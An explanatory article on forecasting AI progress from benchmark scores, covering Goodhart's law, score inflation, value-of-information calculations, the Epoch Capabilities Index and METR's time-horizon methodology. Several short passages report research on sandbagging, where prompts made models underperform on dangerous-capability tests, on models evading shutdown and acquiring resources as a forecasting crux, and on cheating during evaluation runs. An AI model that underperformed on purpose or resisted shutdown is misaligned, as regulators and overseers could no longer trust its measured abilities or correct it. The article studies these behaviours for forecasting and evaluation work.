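# Forecasting AI progress with capability benchmarks, and how optimisation distorts the scores

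## What it means to forecast a benchmark score

Forecasting AI progress with benchmarks means predicting what score AI models will reach on a standard test by a certain date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most forecasters are more interested in slower developments, such as when AI systems will be able to do most research work, but they predict test scores because anyone can check such a prediction within months. AI companies work hard to raise the same scores, so a score may rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Economists and social scientists ran into a similar problem with money supply figures and school tests in the 1970s, and one of their names for it, Goodhart's law, is now used in AI research.

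### Slow questions and quick ones

A long-run question is one that a forecaster really cares about but that takes a long time to resolve. In a typical example, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, tries in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) to date a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a company building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No outsider can look up whether this has happened. The company may never actually face the choice, and two people who agreed on every fact about its engineering could still disagree about whether it had reached the milestone. Over the three months before the update, one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029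 to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They had new evidence, but nothing had happened that could prove the old or new dates wrong.

A question about a benchmark, by comparison, might ask for the longest time horizon that METR will have measured by the end of the year. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an organisation that tests AI models, and a time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The question is settled when METR publishes a figure. Forecasters call the settling of a question by a stated source under stated rules "resolution". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, describes a survey that asked the same panel about both when AGI would arrive and METR's time horizon in the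 near term. The panel consisted of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting).

A benchmark serves as a stand-in when someone forecasts it to help answer a long-run question. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains how the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's measurements to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. The forecasters chose a time horizon at which they expected the milestone to arrive, and used it to set how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need.

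Questions that resolve quickly are useful partly because they correct forecasters early. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, published predictions about AI progress during the year. The following month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. If she had predicted only when AGI would arrive, she might have waited years for such a clear correction.

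They also allow others to score the forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen. Judging this fairly takes many resolved questions, and on AGI there are hardly any. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text was mostly drafted by language models under human direction, lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. The survey figures it cites suggest that long-run forecasts are unstable. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Framing the same definition differently can also shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

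Governments can also use quick measures as early warning. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI systems with very large effects appear in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions. They want officials to watch several leading indicators at once, including time horizons, and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. In one of their examples, plans that assume slow progress would need revision if an AI system completed a software project of several weeks on its own. Forecasting such an indicator gives officials some warning beyond what the indicator itself provides.

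Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, counts immediacy among the properties of a good metric, but also warns that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. If the outcome that matters falls outside the period we can observe, we may not know how an intermediate measure relates to it. Two things can also each correlate with a third without correlating positively with each other. In Manheim's example, tall people and well-coordinated people are both better at basketball, but tall people tend to be less coordinated. Similarly, a benchmark score might correlate with skill at short coding tasks, and that skill with usefulness in research, yet the score could still be a poor guide to usefulness in research.

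### From task to score to claimed ability

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies of what goes wrong with benchmarks. Their definition is fuller than the one above: a benchmark combines test datasets with performance metrics, it represents certain tasks or abilities, and a research community typically adopts it as a common framework for comparing models. Several steps lie between the task and the ability:

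- A task specifies a problem. For example: given a faulty program and a description of the fault, produce a repair.
- A test dataset holds many instances of the task, typically each with its correct answer, and keeps them separate from the data on which the model trained.
- A metric turns the model's outputs into a number, say the percentage of faults that it repaired.
- Someone then makes a claim about ability: the model scored 70%, so it is a competent programmer.

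A benchmark score depends on how the test is run as well as on the model. A model takes the test inside a harness, the software that runs it and supplies its tools, memory, prompts and limits, and the same model can score differently in two harnesses. Small changes in the wording or formatting of prompts can also affect the score substantially. Reuel and colleagues (2024) analysed 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for replicating the results. No more than ten repeated their evaluations or reported statistical significance.

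Researchers most dispute the last step, from number to ability. They call the issue construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its makers claim. Eriksson and colleagues describe an image classifier that was very accurate at finding collapsed lungs on X-rays. It turned out to be detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, which were visible in most of the positive training images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by over 20%. People had drawn the wrong conclusion about the classifier's ability from an accurate count of its correct answers. Professional examinations raise a milder version of the problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of AI evaluation, have pointed out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that such exams emphasise what language models do well.

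A forecasting question about a benchmark covers only the score. A question about the lung classifier would have resolved correctly on its score, even though chest drains in the images helped the classifier achieve it. Anyone who wants to use the result to learn about a long-run question needs other evidence to connect the two.

### Two senses of "target"

In discussions of benchmark forecasting, "target" can mean either the score a forecaster is trying to predict or the score a developer is trying to raise. Goodhart's law concerns the second meaning, since trying to raise a score can make the benchmark less reliable as a measure of capability. Forecasting the score does not have this effect, because writing down a 60% chance that a model will pass a certain score changes nothing about the model. It is easy to conclude otherwise if the two meanings are confused.

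Developers have an incentive to push benchmark scores up because high scores attract customers and investors. Eriksson and colleagues cite research that treats benchmarks as part of corporate marketing. They also report an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. A prominent forecast may add to the incentive by drawing more attention to a benchmark. But the commercial incentive exists without forecasts, and a forecast that nobody at an AI company reads doesn't add to it.

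Safety rules can instead give developers a reason to score low. Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, a category that brings extra duties some developers may want to avoid. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging. In work described in the review, Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that suitable prompts could make models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their results on harmless ones. The experiment does not establish that any company has done this to escape regulation, but a forecaster should consider whether the developer benefits from a high or a low score before assuming that the score is too high.

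### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The law takes its name from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures governments had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode that a blog reposted without attribution, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper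 analysis.

Goodhart's claim is about how a relationship between two quantities changes when somebody uses one of them as a target. He gives two reasons for the change. People under control adjust their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities, who want to report success, may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. Selection may also explain part of what he saw. If someone picks the measure with the best past record out of several, some of that record is probably luck, and the measure will tend to look worse afterwards even if nobody manipulates anything. Forecasters who pick a benchmark because its past trend is tidy run the same risk.

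Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, arrived at a similar law, and Manheim thinks Campbell probably got there first. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a number for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. His clearest illustration was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where a programme paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. Campbell still thought achievement tests might well be valuable where teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose their value once the score is the aim. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

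His second claim goes beyond Goodhart's because it is about harm to the teaching as well as to the statistic. An equivalent in AI would be a field in which researchers put leaderboard positions ahead of understanding, and some critics in the review by Eriksson and colleagues think this has happened.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, had given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and Strathern took it up the next year in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her version covers far more ground than Goodhart's remark. It omits the statistical regularity and the hedge "will tend to". Yet her next sentence describes an effect that varies by degree: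 the more people come to expect a given examination performance, the less well the examination distinguishes between candidates.

### How much a measure weakens

A measure can remain useful after people start to act on it. In Manheim's account, a metric that correlates with a goal will correlate less closely after someone starts to use it. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. A coach who knew only people's heights would still do better by choosing tall players than by picking at random. Manheim also credits metrics with real improvements in medicine, public safety and education, which suggests that incentives don't make every measure useless.

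Score inflation is the part of a score gain that is not matched by a gain in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In symbols:

ΔS = ΔA + I

Here ΔS is the rise in the score, ΔA is the rise that better ability alone would have produced, and I is the inflation. Suppose the best score on a coding benchmark goes from 40% to 60%, and improved coding ability accounts for 15 of the 20 points. Inflation is then 5 points. Treating the whole gain as ability would overstate progress by a third, but ignoring the benchmark would miss a real improvement. If inflation takes a similar share of every developer's gains, the score still ranks the models correctly. If one developer tunes its models to the test and another does not, the ranking can also be misleading.

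The size of I varies from case to case and has to be measured. One cause is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data or search results. Contamination can account for nearly all of a benchmark gain. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces in 2023, it regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. This is an extreme case, and it would be a mistake to interpret every benchmark gain the same way.

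Saturation, a separate problem, occurs when the best models solve so much of a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The models may really have mastered the tasks, but their scores no longer help predict further progress. To check whether scores reflect real ability, evaluators can compare gains on the benchmark with gains on a held-out test, a set of tasks that developers have not seen and cannot tune against.

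Forecasters should adjust for score inflation twice, in opposite directions. The question resolves on the published score, which includes any inflation, so a forecaster who expects developers to tune their models to the benchmark should predict a higher score. When the result arrives, they should subtract the expected inflation before using the score to revise the predicted date of a milestone such as the Automated Coder. A forecaster who makes only the first adjustment can predict the score correctly and still expect the milestone too early.

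## Choosing a benchmark to stand in for a long-run question

A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do most research work must first decide which quick measure to predict in its place. A good stand-in has several properties:

- The answer comes soon, ideally within a year.
- The benchmark has room left before saturation.
- The result carries information about the long-run question. People who think research automation is close should expect a different score from people who think it is decades away.
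- Someone with no stake in the result runs the test and publishes the score.
- Developers find it hard to raise the score without also raising the ability behind it.

Few benchmarks have all of these properties, and improving one often makes another worse. The hardest property to judge by eye is how informative a benchmark is about the long-run question, but a forecaster can quantify it.

### What a pass is worth

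Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the claim that AI will do most research work by 2035. She also asks whether any model will pass a certain score on a coding benchmark by the end of next year. She thinks a pass has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. If a model passes, her new probability for the claim is:

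P(claim | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56%

To see why, imagine 100 possible futures. The claim is true in 30 of them, and a model passes in 27 of those. The claim is false in the other 70, and a model passes in 21 of those. So a model passes in 48 futures, and the claim is true in 27 of them. If no model passes, the claim is true in only 3 of the remaining 52 futures, so her probability drops to about 6%.

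Now suppose developers tune their models to the benchmark, so that a model has a 0.7 probability of passing even if the claim is false. A model then passes in 49 of the 70 futures without research automation. The claim is true in 27 of the 76 futures with a pass, or about 36%, which is only slightly more than the 30% she started with. If she did not know about the tuning, she would raise her estimate to 56%, which is 20 points too high.

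She can also work out in advance how far the answer will move her on average:

average movement = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

Here p is her starting probability, a is the probability of a pass if the claim is true, and b is the probability of a pass if it is false. Tuning cuts the average movement from about 25 percentage points to 8. A threshold that models will almost certainly pass is just as unhelpful, because a and b are then both close to 1.

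Tuning may also raise a. If a rises from 0.9 to 0.97 while b is 0.7, a pass raises her probability to only 37%, but a failure lowers it to 4%. A failure is therefore strong evidence when every developer has been working on the benchmark. In practice, b is harder to estimate. One way is to list the mundane reasons a model could pass, such as having memorised the answers or being tested on tasks much tidier than real research.

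### Which early indicators would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people to make this kind of judgement about a different long-run question, whether AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration from April and May 2023, in which 11 people who were sceptical of the danger, most of them superforecasters, worked with 11 who were concerned about it to find out why they disagreed. They spent eight weeks looking for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most on average. Their views converged very little. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute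 the change to the discussions.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI risk, but such a finding would have raised their median estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. They gave the finding a median probability of 1%, against 25% in the concerned group. Most of the expected agreement would therefore come from the concerned participants worrying a little less if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

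Progress in many other AI capabilities was not a strong crux, and neither were near-term economic effects. Ordinary benchmarks can still be useful for other questions. A model's ability to evade shutdown bears directly on how dangerous it is, but a higher score on a coding test may matter more to someone forecasting research automation. Jhrosenberg and colleagues also think better benchmarks may provide better cruxes.

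For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned the warning signs they named into 75 forecasting questions. They then measured the value of information of some of these questions, which is how much the answer would move someone's forecast on average, weighted by how likely each answer is. They express this as a percentage of the value of knowing the answer to the long-run question itself, which is the maximum possible. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives the event in one question a 20% chance of happening. If the event would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%, the question is worth about 5% of the maximum.

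Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. A well-known bet on the Turing test scored 0.27% and a question about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. The highest-rated question for 2030, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. But the study had at most eight superforecasters, and one of them accounted for much of that 3.55%. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. Four of the most informative questions are now open for anyone to forecast in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

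The same question could also be worth much more to one group than to another. The question of whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040 scored 4.19% among concerned experts but 0.14% among superforecasters. Only four experts rated it, so the figures are rough, but they fit the Bayes example, in which the value of a benchmark result depends on what the person using it already believes.

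### Where the criteria conflict

Forecasters may have to give up information to get an early answer. Experts in the study by McCaslin and colleagues rated questions resolving in 2050 or 2070 at 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.63% for questions resolving in 2030. The superforecasters saw little difference, at 1.5% and 1.2%.

The most revealing measures may also lack an independent scorer. Sarma and colleagues think the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure this, but competition gives them reasons not to share what they find. A forecaster may have to choose between a company's own figure for what she cares about and an outsider's figure for something less relevant.

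Tests that a computer can mark give quick, objective results, but they may leave out what makes real work difficult. MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, requires a model to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The model gets the documentation and a working copy, so it can check exactly what the program should output. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, said on the podcast Epoch After Hours in 2026 that models can keep working on such precisely specified tasks for a very long time. Researchers rarely have a finished copy of the result to compare their work with. Another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses unsolved mathematics problems, but it can include only those whose solutions a program can verify. Greg Burnham, who heads Epoch's benchmarking team, admits that this restriction is somewhat unnatural.

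The most useful benchmarks are difficult enough to last but already within reach of some models. If every model scores close to zero, a benchmark has plenty of room before saturation, but its scores don't show which models are better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that future performance is especially hard to forecast before scores start to climb steeply.

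Secrecy protects a test from targeted optimisation but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recommends that benchmark makers keep their live questions secret and publish their procedures. Outsiders could then examine how the makers write and score their questions, but would still have to trust them about the questions themselves.

### How long fixed tests last

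A single fixed test is the simplest stand-in, because a forecaster can compare its scores from different years until models saturate it.

Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a recent case of rapid saturation. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The first score is for the original 50 problems, and the second is for a corrected set of 43 that Epoch released in June 2026 after finding errors across the wider FrontierMath collection. Errors in a benchmark can keep the highest achievable score below 100%, so a forecaster who attributes that ceiling to the limits of current models will underestimate them.

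Burnham's example of a durable benchmark is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Experts in different fields tried each other's questions to check, for instance, that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raised the scores sharply in 2024 but did not saturate the test.

| Benchmark | Start | Later result | Time taken | Source |
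|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 2019 | Models outperformed humans | Within 18 months | Esposito and Zhang |
| GPQA (science questions) | End of 2023 | Saturated in winter 2025, in Burnham's judgement | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | July 2025, best score about 5% | 97.6% in September 2026, on the corrected set | 14 months | QbitAI |
| MirrorCode (rebuilding programs) | Still in development at the time of the podcast | Models had solved many of the early tasks | Partly saturated before release | Epoch AI |

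Esposito and Zhang use a simple model to show why fixed tests lose their value. They call a benchmark's power to separate the best models its validity, B, and add up the contributions of its individual questions:

B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

In this formula, θ is the difficulty of a question, c is the capability of the best models and ω is the weight of the question. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, because a question separates models best when it is about as hard as they can manage. The last factor, z, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or models can predict the question, through contamination or tuning. With z at 0.5, a question counts half as much as it otherwise would. As models improve, c rises above the difficulty of the easy questions, and only the hardest ones still help distinguish between models.

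Replacing those questions requires experts, who are scarce. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost rises ever more steeply as models improve, but this follows from their assumption about the price of expert work. Anson Ho, the podcast's host, raised a similar worry that developers of new benchmarks may spend millions of dollars on tests that last a year or two at most. Adamczewski replied that the information from benchmarks also becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. Burnham suggested comparing the cost of benchmarks with the revenue of AI companies. He also recommended releasing a small sample of tasks early, to find out whether models can already do them before working for months on the rest.

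Another solution is to use tasks that can be made harder. MirrorCode can in principle include programs of anywhere from ten lines to tens of millions. Adamczewski intended it to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before its release. The largest programs he had definitely included had about 100,000 lines. No model had completed the hardest of these, but he guessed that models could with more compute.

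Burnham does not regard saturation as a failure, since even a benchmark that models master on the day of its release shows what they can do. Such a benchmark is useful for describing today's models, but it does not help a forecaster with an open question about next year's score.

### Time horizons

A time horizon has no fixed maximum like 100%, and it is easier to relate to a long-run question because it is measured in task length. A forecaster can ask what length of task a model would have to complete before it could do most research work, as the AI Futures Project did for its Automated Coder. She still has to decide whether success on test tasks of that length would carry over to research.

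A time horizon has no upper limit, but models can still saturate the tasks used to measure it. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Longer tasks also need good estimates of how long people take to do them, and these are expensive to get. Adamczewski thinks the hardest MirrorCode task that models can definitely do would take an engineer several weeks without AI, but he calls this estimate extremely speculative.

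### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A composite index combines many tests, so it can continue after any one of them saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues, three of whom worked at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. They place models and benchmarks on the same scale in four steps:

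1. They collect benchmark results and leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. In the 2025 paper this left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.
2. They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α × (C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.
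3. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values.
4. They fix the scale, because adding the same amount to every C and D would leave all the expected scores unchanged. They give WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measure everything else relative to it.

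On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them expected scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a difference of only 10 points. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, they would score 31% and 79%, so the harder test shows the same difference in capability much more clearly.

The method can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose one model has results only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones. If other models have been tested on both kinds, their scores show how much harder the new benchmarks are, so the first two models can be compared. The published ECI uses the same approach with newer data and different units. Epoch gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

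Tuning a model to one benchmark should affect its score on an index less than its score on that benchmark. An index offers less protection if a developer tunes its models to many of the included benchmarks. Gaps between a model's actual and expected scores can suggest gaming, but they can also reflect real specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench. The researchers acknowledge that a single number can't represent such differences. They also warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

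An index score is harder to interpret in terms of research automation. Ho and colleagues tried to make the scale easier to interpret by relating it to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models, and a close fit can easily occur by chance with so few. This suggests that an index is usually a better guide to time horizons than a single benchmark. But time horizons also come from test tasks, so the close fit is not evidence that either measure predicts how much real research AI can do.

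### Revenue and productivity

Forecasters can also use measures other than test scores. One question in the study by McCaslin and colleagues was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, would double every two years until 2030. Superforecasters rated this question at 1.68% of the maximum value of information, above every popular platform question in the comparison. Concerned experts rated it at 0.64%. These ratings again concern the risk of human extinction, so they do not show how useful revenue would be for forecasting research automation.

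Developers can't raise revenue by training a model on test answers, and customers have some reason to notice whether a product works. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly businesses adopt new tools, so it could rise for years because more firms were using existing abilities. It is also hard to check independently, since private companies don't have to publish audited accounts. Revenue is most useful alongside a benchmark, because the two can mislead for different reasons. If test scores rise but customers don't spend more, the scores may be inflated, although slow adoption could produce the same pattern.

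Sarma and colleagues also consider capital investment informative, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But investment reflects what people expect AI to do, so a forecaster who treats it as independent evidence may be copying other people's forecasts.

Measured productivity is closer to the long-run question because it concerns how much work people get done with AI. Personal impressions are a poor substitute. When Burnham asked how much AI had sped up the development of MirrorCode, Adamczewski reluctantly guessed a factor of two, and noted that METR's research had found people to be bad at estimating this. A controlled experiment can give a better answer, but it takes time to recruit people and record their work, and developers may release better models before the results come out.

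## Computing a time horizon and its margin of error

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. It gives people and AI models the same tasks, times the people, counts how often each model succeeds, and fits a curve to the results. Every step adds some error, so a forecaster who predicts METR's next figure is predicting that error as well as the model's ability.

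### Tasks and human times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people one minute to 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. METR wrote the other 66, which take people 1 to 30 seconds and make it possible to measure early models such as GPT-2, which could do almost nothing longer. In one three-second task, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. A computer scores every task.

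To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations (the nth root of the product of n durations). If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

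These task times describe someone new to the job. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix real issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. A two-hour task therefore takes a freelancer or new employee two hours, but may take someone who knows the project much less.

METR's conventions also affect the estimated task times. METR uses geometric means, and in a reply to critics, one of the paper's main authors at METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher. METR also ignores failed attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes more than five, so counting failures would raise the estimates. The author says METR leaves them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

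### Repeated runs

Kwa and colleagues had each model attempt each task about eight times, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current number as six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for attempts in which the model cheated.

METR groups tasks that are close variants of each other into families. To stop a large family from dominating the result, it divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

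Six runs of one task carry much less information than single runs of six different tasks, because a model tends to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result for 83% of the pairs of model and task, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. METR therefore needs more tasks to measure a model more precisely, since extra runs of the old ones help only a little.

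### The success curve

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope. The difference log2 h − log2 t is the number of times t would have to double to reach h. When t equals h, the difference is zero, so p is 50%. A larger b makes the chance of success fall more sharply as tasks get longer.

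Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is:

p(240) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.7 × 2)) = 1 / (1 + 4.06) ≈ 20%

The same model should complete 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. At this slope the formula is almost the same as h / (h + t), which is easier to work out by hand. For a four-hour task, it gives 60 / (60 + 240), or 20%.

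The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. It lies 1.39 / b doublings below the 50% horizon, where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4. With b at 0.7 this is about two doublings, so the model in the example has an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.5 and 0.7. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.7 here is about 1.0 in its notation.)

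METR fits the curve by finding the values of h and b that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. It then reads both horizons off that curve, so they are not separate measurements. If a new model passes a few very long tasks that its predecessor failed, the fitted curve may become shallower, and the 80% horizon may fall even though the model is no worse at any task. METR does not report a 99% horizon. According to an estimate in the reply, doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

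### The trend across models

METR plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log2 h = c + d / D

Here d is the release date in days, c is a constant and D is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, horizons multiply by about 3.4 each year.

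METR released a larger suite, TH1.1, in January 2026, and now calls the original one TH1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total to 228. It made the change partly because TH1 had too few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. TH1.1 has 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, up from 14. METR also moved to a different evaluation system, Inspect, but this explains only a small part of the changes in the results.

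| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with TH1 figures for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. On TH1.1, horizons multiply by about 3.6 each year if the trend starts in 2019, by seven if it starts in 2023 and by 17 if it starts in 2024. The task suite matters too. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. Because the older models moved down and the newer ones moved up, the trend line became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

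On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. According to a METR research note, the software had been penalising steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because most tasks in the suite are shorter than those horizons. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. Its curve falls to 50% at about four hours if the slope is 0.7, but at nearly seven hours if the slope is 0.5. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

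METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, with a suite called TH2. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that TH2 adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended and need judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology publication The Information as reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

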